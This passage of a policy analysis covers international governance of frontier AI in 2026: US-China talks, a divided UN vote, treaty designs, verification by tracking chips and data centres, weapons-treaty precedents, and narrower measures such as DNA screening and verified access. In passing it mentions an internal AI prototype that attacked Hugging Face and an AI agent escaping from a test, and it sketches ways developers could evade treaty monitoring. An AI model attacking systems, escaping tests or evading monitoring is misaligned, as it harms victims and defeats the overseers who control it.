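Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement concerns armies more than frontier developers. Trump announced that he and Xi would also create some common safety mechanisms (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). Their next meeting is expected at the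 G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would address the same problem as the conditional treaty's auditors, but neither side would have to act on the results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Trump's speech to the General Assembly partly supports this view. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), but he did not rule out a deal with China alone.

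### The split at the United Nations

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but cannot regulate. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the American view that the panel, and a related UN dialogue on AI governance, went well beyond the organisation's mandate.

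The consensus had broken down by November, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. About two fifths of the UN's 193 members voted in favour. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and Brazil, China and India among the supporters.

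The draft is meant to support the scientific panel and the UN dialogue. It opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries, but does not cover military uses. The European Union had welcomed the panel in February but objected to this text, so the dispute must be about more than whether the panel should exist. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so adopting the draft would not create a binding rule.

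The vote suggests that a treaty for all countries would have to offer something besides safety. In Goldberg's interview with her, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says she thinks there is disagreement among governments, especially between rich and poor countries, about what makes AI dangerous. A government that fears being left without the technology will not be keen on rules that mainly slow its spread. Balakrishnan seems to have had this in mind when he asked for a meaningful stake for every state, including those without advanced models.

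### How far the agreements are from the designs

| Text | Binding? | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | China |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | No | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India (first list) |
| US-China channel and dialogue, September 2026 | No | All other states |
| Singapore's proposal, 26 September 2026 | No, an idea for a treaty | Not open for signature |
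| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | No | All other governments |
| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | No | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | No | China |
| Russian draft resolution, November 2026 | No, even if adopted | United States and European Union opposed it |

Parts of the conditional treaty already exist as promises. Companies agreed in Paris to outside testing and in Washington to outside auditors, and several governments have institutes that can test frontier models. But none of these agreements lets an international body halt a training run, so the company, or at best its own government, decides what to do after an alarming test result.

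The MIRI agreement is much further from happening. It would require the United States and China to count chips together. The San Francisco Declaration instead commits the United States to protecting chips and other technology with a group of partners that doesn't include China. The same tracking methods might one day serve both purposes, but the United States and China would first have to stop using control over chips mainly against each other.

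Setting conditions on market access would need the smallest change, because many signatories of the Call could start with their own laws, and the European Union already regulates the most capable models sold there. India and Japan would add much buying power, and LaForge and Orr count on both. But neither was on the Call's first list, and both joined the United States in San Francisco. They may hesitate to impose conditions on American companies while building supply chains with Washington.

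Incident reporting has the widest support. It appears in the Call, the Paris declaration and the US-China agreement, and it doesn't require anyone to give up a model. If there had been a duty to warn foreign victims within, say, three days, Australia would have learned of the Medicare break-in weeks earlier. Incident reporting is probably the easiest element of these designs to turn into a binding rule. It would help most with reckless developers, whose accidents have so far left time for repairs. It would help very little against a malicious actor who uses a model to start an epidemic, because the disease could already be spreading by the time anyone had an incident to report.

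## Whether such rules could be enforced

A government will not restrain its own AI companies for long if it suspects that a rival government is letting others race ahead. Binding rules therefore need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact can work without trust if it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Enforcement depends largely on what inspectors can see.

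### What inspectors could check

New chips are the easiest thing to track because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that governments could halt production at any factory they could not track. A secret factory would be hard to equip. Shipping one ASML machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

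Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report these figures, estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with sales records and spies could find more.

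Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because the cooling equipment is visible. A smaller data centre may look like any other building. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations (FLOP) a second, which is plausible for an H100, 10,000 chips need about 290 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Someone who wanted to hide such a run from satellites would have to train for longer at a smaller site or split the work between several sites.

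Inside a registered data centre, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. They could also watch the gates to make sure no chips enter or leave unrecorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible within two years, since many data centres already have fences and cameras. If inspectors still had doubts, they could have the power cut off and check that it stayed off. That would be reliable but expensive, because the chips could no longer run existing models either.

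Inspectors could not use any of this equipment to determine whether a model is dangerous, or whether a company's researchers have found a way to train the next one with far fewer chips. To find out, auditors would have to test models, read internal records and interview staff, and employees would need legal protection if they reported a violation. METR lacked these powers when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. A treaty could require each government to give auditors these powers by law.

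### Few developers and many users

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Inspectors could watch most large training runs by visiting a limited number of sites, but the users of a published model could be anywhere.

A large project also needs people, and any of them might talk. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IX*, part of an annotated draft treaty, cites the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, David Luan, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Suppose a secret project employed 150 people and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of revealing it. The chance that at least one would do so within a year is

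1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 78%.

With a single user at home, it would be 1 per cent. Barnett thinks that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers in secret. Secret projects will become harder to detect if AI takes over more of the research, since they would then need fewer people.

A treaty would therefore affect small actors mainly through the systems that developers make available to them. Inspectors would never check a terrorist's laptop, so the treaty would help only if the terrorist could not get a dangerous model.

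Controls on developers have to work before anyone copies the weights. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a government that had deleted all its copies of a dangerous model could not prove to another government that none remained. The threat of a penalty might still deter future releases, but it could not retrieve weights that were already released.

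### How long a limit on training would last

Barnett cites estimates that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, from work that Ho, Scher and their colleagues published between 2024 and 2026. If the amount needed falls r-fold a year, the time before a smaller amount of computation is enough is

years = log(computation needed now ÷ smaller amount) ÷ log(r).

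Suppose training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed must fall a hundredfold before a developer can reach that ability within the limit. If it falls threefold each year, this takes log(100) ÷ log(3), or about 4.2 years.

The table applies the formula to the two ends of Barnett's range and two rates in between. It also shows how many H100s it would take to finish the training in 290 days.

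| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough (100 chips) | Until 10^22 FLOP is enough (1 chip) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

A cap at 10^24 FLOP would thus delay the ability by about one to four years, if everyone obeyed it and the gains continued at the same rate. By then the forbidden project would need only 100 chips instead of 10,000. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 100 H100s would cost about $3 million. They would use about 100 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect.

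Member states could lower the cap as training methods improved, but not indefinitely. Once one chip can do the training in less than a year, inspectors would have to look for single computers. The last column is therefore a generous upper limit on how long inspections could help. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion but give no date. They expect searching for hidden chips to fail before tracking new chips or monitoring registered sites does. If governments tracked every new chip, though, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began.

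A cap set too close to the amount of compute that a dangerous ability requires would hold for a much shorter time. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP and the ability required 3 × 10^26, the delay would be one year if efficiency rose 3-fold a year and about five months if it rose 16-fold. Barnett thinks that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. These restrictions would slow efficiency gains, but they would be harder to verify than a count of chips because researchers can move abroad or work in classified programmes.

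Developers could also avoid a limit without better training methods. They might split one training run across many sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor, though internet providers might notice the traffic between them. They could also run a model for longer on each problem, which improves its results without further training, so a rule that counts only training computation would not cover it.

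The time gained is still long compared with the wait without a rule. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a small actor now waits about that long for a published model with a new ability. Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and most Chinese companies publish their best models. If a treaty stopped everyone from training the first model with that ability, the small actor would have to wait at least a year, and perhaps four. A treaty that came into force after the training would add delay only for as long as the company could keep the weights secure.

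More than two dozen researchers proposed a much longer pause in October 2026. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run existing ones, as two of the researchers explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Members of the group write in Mint that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. They accept that it may be impossible to detect one computer training a small model, but an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's frontier.

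A decade is possible but optimistic. On the table's assumptions, a run that needs 300,000 chips today would need a single chip after about 11 years if the yearly gain is 3-fold, but after only four and a half years if it is 16-fold. The pause itself might slow those gains by an unknown amount, since researchers need training chips to try out new methods.

### The record of weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons without inspections. It came into force in 1975 and has 189 parties, but it relies almost entirely on voluntary reports and good faith, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Governments have resisted creating an inspection body, partly because inspectors might expose drug companies' commercial secrets, and AI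 companies would object to inspections for the same reason.

Chemical weapons are also easy to hide in a civilian industry, yet governments accepted inspections for them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But inspections did not stop Syria, which was willing to cheat and had a powerful ally, from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. The most useful lesson for frontier AI is that private companies can operate under international inspection. The organisation has no such power over AI companies, as Sofi (2026) notes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. It cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its models for outside review, even if they help people design nerve agents.

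Nuclear safeguards are the closest model for enforcing rules on AI training. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep account of uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and can't be made without large facilities. Advanced chips are scarce for similar reasons. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a similar agency for AI, backed by an agreement that would keep advanced chips from spreading as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty says little about how inspections work. According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, each country settled the details with the IAEA, so diplomats could sign an AI treaty without first agreeing on every detail of inspection.

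The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in three ways. A bomb still takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls every year. A finished model, unlike a bomb, can be copied. Most chips also do ordinary work for private customers, so inspectors cannot treat a large stock alone as suspicious. A Foreign Affairs essay, summarised in Russian by Minval Politika, likewise warns that nuclear material is easier to track than the components of AI. It adds that states built nuclear weapons and keep them under tight control, while private companies develop AI faster than states can regulate it.

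The nuclear record is also mixed. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments later gave inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that agree to them. An AI treaty that monitored registered data centres but did too little to find hidden ones would repeat that mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on registered sites than on hidden ones.

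Whether AI is more like uranium enrichment or biology therefore depends on what the treaty controls. Training a frontier model today resembles enriching uranium because both require large, expensive facilities. Using a published model is more like biology, where the equipment is cheap and common and most of the work is harmless. If training becomes cheap enough for ordinary companies, it will resemble biology too, and inspections will find much less.

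### Secrets and cheating

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that every additional assurance about AI may also reveal valuable secrets. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may learn how the company trains its models. Governments might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. The article bases its argument on the 1963 negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two countries failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

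Better technology could reduce this conflict. Engineers are working on chips that could prove how much training they have done without revealing the method. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other could make an agreement later. They support this work whether or not a treaty is desirable now, as they are not sure that slowing AI down would be worth the downsides.

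How good the inspections have to be depends on what a cheat could gain. Let d be the probability that inspectors catch a secret project, G the gain if they don't, and L the loss if they do. Cheating pays when

(1 − d) × G > d × L.

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, a better than even chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the gain is ten times the loss, inspectors need a better than 91 per cent chance of catching it. A government that expects to dominate the world by building the most powerful AI first would put the gain very high, so inspections that would satisfy everyone else might not deter it.

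*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This is plausible if both governments fear that a race will end in catastrophe, because winning would be worth little. It is less plausible if either expects a small lead to become permanent. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. The evidence on chips and data centres supports this claim for large training runs at registered sites. The support is weaker for hidden projects, and it weakens further each year as training methods improve.

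### Lewis's conditions for an agreement

Lewis also set out conditions for an agreement on AI in the August 2026 essay where he called biological weapons hard to use. He wrote that the parties must see the threat the same way and agree that they need to address it. The talks, in his view, should have few participants but must include China. Governments have done a good deal since then, so his conditions can be compared with events.

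**A shared threat.** This condition is partly met. Lewis points out that the Cuban Missile Crisis inspired a generation of arms agreements because leaders on both sides remembered one world war and feared another. AI has had no comparable crisis. Fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Each government has also publicly mentioned dangers that do not depend on the other's intentions. But according to the Foreign Affairs essay, incidents like the Hugging Face attack are unlikely to sustain political pressure, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not yet done great damage.

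**The will to act.** Lewis wrote that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. Less than a month later, China agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, so he was too pessimistic about talks. But War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. They are closer to Cold War hotlines and notifications than to arms control. Trump and Xi's second meeting, in November, also produced no limit on development.

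In the United States, the main political obstacle to a binding agreement is President Trump, who opposes binding rules. Four in five American voters want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate after the November elections. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. Only a president can negotiate a treaty, which the Senate would also need a two-thirds majority to approve.

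**Few participants.** The dialogue between Washington and Beijing meets this condition, but most of the other efforts do not. Lewis considers the United Nations too large to start such talks, and the split over Russia's resolution gives that view some support. He also does not want companies to take part as the equals of states, yet companies signed the Paris declaration alongside governments. He may underestimate how much other countries can contribute, because companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan would be essential to tracking chips.

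**China's inclusion.** China is taking part in the dialogue, but its terms for a binding agreement may be hard to meet. Lewis warns that China may negotiate to slow the United States down, as it did in earlier arms talks when it proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Beijing, in turn, worries that Washington will use the language of arms control to make its lead permanent. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in Chinese state media, raises this concern while accepting the principle of reciprocal constraints.

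Both suspicions have some basis. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, so a treaty that froze each country's stock of chips would preserve that advantage. A cap on the size of training runs would apply equally to both countries, but the leader would have to stop first while the other caught up. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. Such pressure might persuade China to negotiate, but it might also convince Beijing that the talks are meant to contain China.

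Lewis's conditions are a reasonable guide to why there is no treaty yet, but the first two would probably change within weeks of a serious AI disaster. Governments would then need inspection methods that engineers had already built and tested.

### What a leaky rule could still do

Supporters of limits do not need them to last forever. Barnett, who also helped to write the MIRI agreement, mainly wants governments to keep the option of restraint open. He thinks that registering chips and keeping their production in a few places would cost relatively little now, but that once chips are widespread and weights are published, they would be difficult or impossible to take back. This is a good argument for registering chips early, even for people who oppose a cap on training and governments that are still undecided.

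A limit in one country could also slow others down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal their weights and methods, so a slower American frontier would leave them with less to copy. If so, American restraint could last longer than the six-and-a-half-month gap between the two countries' models suggests. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying, and a Chinese company that had caught up would no longer need to copy. Lifland and colleagues would start with American law and extend it abroad. This avoids waiting for Beijing but gives up some of the bargaining power a joint deal would offer.

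Even an imperfect rule could therefore delay a dangerous ability by months or years. The delay is worth more if people use it to prepare, for example by strengthening defences against disease, and less if the rule drives development into secret projects that nobody audits.

### States outside the treaty

Israel, Egypt and Syria have remained outside the Biological Weapons Convention for half a century, according to Prior. A few holdouts would do little harm to a treaty on frontier AI as long as they had few chips. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of them, but that the treaty could become unworkable if they acquired enough untracked hardware.

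Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries benefits including security guarantees and access to data centres for permitted uses. They also propose economic sanctions, visa bans, and controls on the export of chips and chip-making equipment. Export controls look the most promising, because a country that cannot make advanced chips has to buy them from companies in countries that could join the treaty. But they do not help against a country that stocked up on chips before the treaty began.

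Members might also break the rules. Finke expects the usual response to be sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against itself. He therefore thinks a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation, which matters more while it still gains from trade with the others. In a more ambitious design, the members would jointly hold digital keys to one another's data centres, and any of them could stop the others' training by withholding its key. This would make enforcement much faster, but a government would have to let its rivals switch off part of its economy.

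Using force against a suspected project would be far riskier than imposing sanctions, because detection from a distance produces false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 buildings in a country use enough electricity to hide a forbidden data centre, and that five of them contain one. A method that detects 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other buildings would flag about 204 in total, of which only four or five would contain a forbidden data centre. Lewis recalls that the United States once bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan because satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. The only good way to tell a forbidden data centre from a cold store or a bank's computers is to go inside, and a government that has stayed out of the treaty has no duty to admit inspectors.

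## Whether narrower measures would do the same work

A binding rule on AI development fails the second question of the proportionality test if a milder measure would protect people equally well. The main alternatives leave developers free to train any model. Most block a later step between a harmful plan and mass harm, while liability makes carelessness more expensive.

| Measure | Step it blocks | Who must act | What gets past it |
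|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Turning a design into an organism | Companies that make DNA | A company that doesn't screen; a sequence the software doesn't recognise |
| Verified access | Getting expert help from a model | AI developers | Open or stolen weights; resellers; a less careful developer |
| Faster repair of software | Turning a flaw into a break-in | Software makers and their customers | Flaws that attackers find first; machines nobody updates |
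| Disease surveillance and vaccines | Turning a few infections into a pandemic | Health authorities and drug companies | A disease that spreads before anyone notices |
| Liability | A careless test or release | Legislators and courts | Damage greater than the developer can pay for |

### Checking orders for DNA

Companies make DNA to the sequences that laboratories order. Those that screen orders compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Screening can stop someone who has learned from an AI how to make a virus but doesn't have one. Bleek thought Aum Shinrikyo's greatest hurdle was obtaining a suitable agent, and AI alone does not remove that hurdle. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but that nobody can manufacture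 one without vital parts of the biology supply chain.

Screening DNA orders against a list can miss dangerous sequences, because two different sequences can do the same job and the software may recognise only one of them. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that researchers used open-source design software to produce variants that screening tools did not reliably catch, though they later patched the gap. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough once novel organisms become easy to design, a capability it considers well beyond today's AI. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends, among other measures, checking the logs behind an order before making the DNA. The logs might reveal what the designer wanted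 even if the sequence matches nothing on the list.

Screening would not stop someone who already works with a dangerous organism, as Bruce Ivins did.

### Access for verified users

A developer can offer everyone a limited model and reserve dangerous abilities for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers. Anyone could use limited models anonymously, people would have to register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. *Know your scientist* applies the idea to biology, modelled on banks' checks on their customers. American funding agencies could make grants conditional on institutions vetting the researchers who use biological AI tools, probably without new legislation.

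Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biology, cites human genome data as a precedent in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Scientists can use such data through managed access, but it is not available for anyone to misuse.

Companies already restrict who can use their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing check users' identities, monitor what they do and can withdraw access, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* But each company decides for itself whom to trust. The checks can also fall short of what governments want. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, after a report that someone had got around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models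 for everyone for 18 days.

Verified access works only while nobody else offers the same ability without verification. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found that they were quite comparable in ability to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, favours giving cyber defenders powerful models before others get them. But in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, IAPS expects the abilities to spread through stolen weights, unauthorised access and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Chinese developers may take several months to catch up, but OpenAI came close to matching the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within weeks.

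Verified access gives defenders a head start of weeks or months. They can repair a lot of software in that time, but they cannot build a worldwide system for detecting new diseases.

### Notification in place of a licence

Federico Fusco, a legal scholar at Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, would legally require developers to give different users different levels of access to some AI models, but would not require a licence. In a paper of 16 November 2026, which Biometric Update describes, he argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence or has an incident to report. Developers would also have to notify a regulator in confidence, and assess and reduce the risks. These duties would apply only where a model has serious hacking ability and its exposure to misuse is foreseeable, which should spare most small developers. Developers would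 assess the model in the form they plan to deploy, and reassess it after an update or a failure of the safeguards.

A licence makes a developer wait for permission. The difference between a licence and Fusco's proposal depends on what the regulator can do after reading the developer's notification. A regulator that could block the release would in effect be issuing licences, while one that could only record the notification would have little influence on a reckless developer.

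This problem has already arisen with the American government's confidential reviews. An executive order in June directed officials to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviews before release are reasonable in principle, but objects that without published thresholds and deadlines they depend on officials' discretion. She recommends following export controls, where the government publishes the technical limits but keeps its methods of assessment secret. Fusco's regulator could also publish its limits, and keep only the details of particular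 flaws confidential.

His proposal covers hacking but not biology, so it addresses only part of the danger. If the duty to notify began only when a company prepared a release, it would not have covered the internal prototype that attacked Hugging Face either.

### Repairing software faster

In June 2026 Google told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They planned to attack many victims through the flaw, but Google warned the maker, which fixed it before the attack could begin. At the time this was the only confirmed case Google had seen of an attacker developing such an exploit with AI.

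Repairing a software flaw protects equally well against a criminal and an AI agent that has escaped from a test, so this measure also reduces the risk from reckless developers. But CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that defenders must be able to decide which flaws matter most and fix them, as well as find them. Suppose AI finds 1,000 serious flaws a month and engineers can repair 600. The backlog then grows by 400 a month, and attackers with a similar model can find the same flaws. After engineers write a repair, a hospital or power company may still take months to install it.

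Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, wants to adapt an existing practice in which security researchers privately tell a software maker about a flaw and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Its proposal, Responsible Advanced Access, would give defenders a similar head start with AI models that have advanced hacking abilities. This would work best if every developer that reached a new level of ability gave defenders the same head start.

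### Catching an epidemic early

Disease surveillance and vaccines can limit how many people a deliberately released disease kills, though they cannot stop an attacker from releasing it. Suppose an outbreak begins with ten people and doubles every five days. After 30 days there are 640 cases, and after 60 days about 41,000. Doctors who noticed the outbreak on day 30 instead of day 60 would face one sixty-fourth as many cases.

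The researcher writing in War on the Rocks thinks the most important defence against AI-designed viruses is the ability to counter pandemics of known ones, because he does not think AI can yet invent a virus from scratch. If he is right, vaccines and drugs prepared against natural diseases would also help against many attacks. They would be worth preparing even if AI added little to the danger. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, also wants to use AI to improve surveillance and speed up the development of medicines, according to Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*.

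Good preparation might also discourage an attack, since an attacker who expects doctors to contain the disease has less to gain. RAND counts preparedness as a form of deterrence for this reason, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Such deterrence should work better on a government than on someone who wants to die with their victims.

### Making developers pay

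Liability would make a developer pay for harm caused by its carelessness, and let it use its knowledge of its own models to decide which precautions are worth their cost. This works well for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim is known and the developer can afford the damages, but poorly for catastrophes, where the damages could exceed everything the company has.

Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of killing ten million people, and a court would award $1 million for each death. The expected damage is $100 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would therefore expect to profit from a release that brought in $5 billion, even though the expected damage is twenty times that. Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a reason to inspect the company's safeguards, but no insurer could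 cover the full $10 trillion in damages if the ten million deaths occurred.

Liability is harder to apply to deliberate misuse, because the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Victims may also have to sue in a foreign court, or may never find out which model the criminal used. OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their records for incidents, and heavy liability could discourage companies from doing so. A law could reduce that problem by penalising concealment more severely than an accident the company reports promptly.

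### RAND's nine defences

RAND has combined several of these measures into one strategy against biological attacks. The plan that RAND (2026) published on 18 August has nine parts:

- Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through verified access and safeguards for open models.
- One expands screening of the materials needed for a weapon and of the customers who order them.
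- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments.
- Three deter attacks, through early warning, attribution (finding out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks.

The strategy covers only attacks at least ten times as bad as COVID-19. Guerra, its lead author, put confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million in a RAND podcast (2026), so the threshold would be roughly 70 million deaths. That is far below the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation.

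In October ScholarPeer reported on the same study and explained its main distinction, between blocking attackers and deterring them. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but it mostly cannot stop a state programme, which has its own experts and suppliers. Other governments have to deter the state by convincing it that an attack would fail or bring serious consequences. RAND divided possible attackers into six types and found that those who are easier to block, such as groups driven by ideology, may be harder to deter.

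This distinction favours narrower measures, because the case for binding rules is mainly about small actors, whom denial is most likely to stop. But a small group with money and training may be closer to a state than to a lone novice. Suppose there are four layers of defence and each stops 80 per cent of attempts. If the layers fail independently, only 0.16 per cent of attempts succeed. Now suppose one attacker in twenty is skilled enough that each layer stops only 20 per cent of their attempts. About 2.2 per cent of all attempts then succeed, roughly fourteen times as many, and skilled attackers make nearly all of them. The layers stop most novices, who so far seem to gain little from AI in the laboratory, but let through many attempts by trained people, who may gain more.

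Better detection could catch some of the rest. Someone who queries several AI models and orders from several suppliers may look harmless to each company. The pattern may become clear only when the companies pool what they know, according to the summary of the plan in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. A system for pooling this information would also collect a good deal about honest scientists, and no single company or agency could build it.

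The plan is a design, so it is not evidence of how many attacks its layers would stop. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest parts would take more than four years to build.

### When everyone has the capability

The long-term case for these measures is that limits on AI models will eventually stop working. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that as training gets cheaper, more developers can build a model with a given level of ability. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each using more computation than OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually require governments to supervise individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

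They therefore want society to adapt, meaning that it should reduce the harm that a given AI ability does once people have it. For a cyberattack on essential infrastructure such as a power grid, they distinguish three kinds of adaptation:

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements that help countries prosecute attackers abroad.
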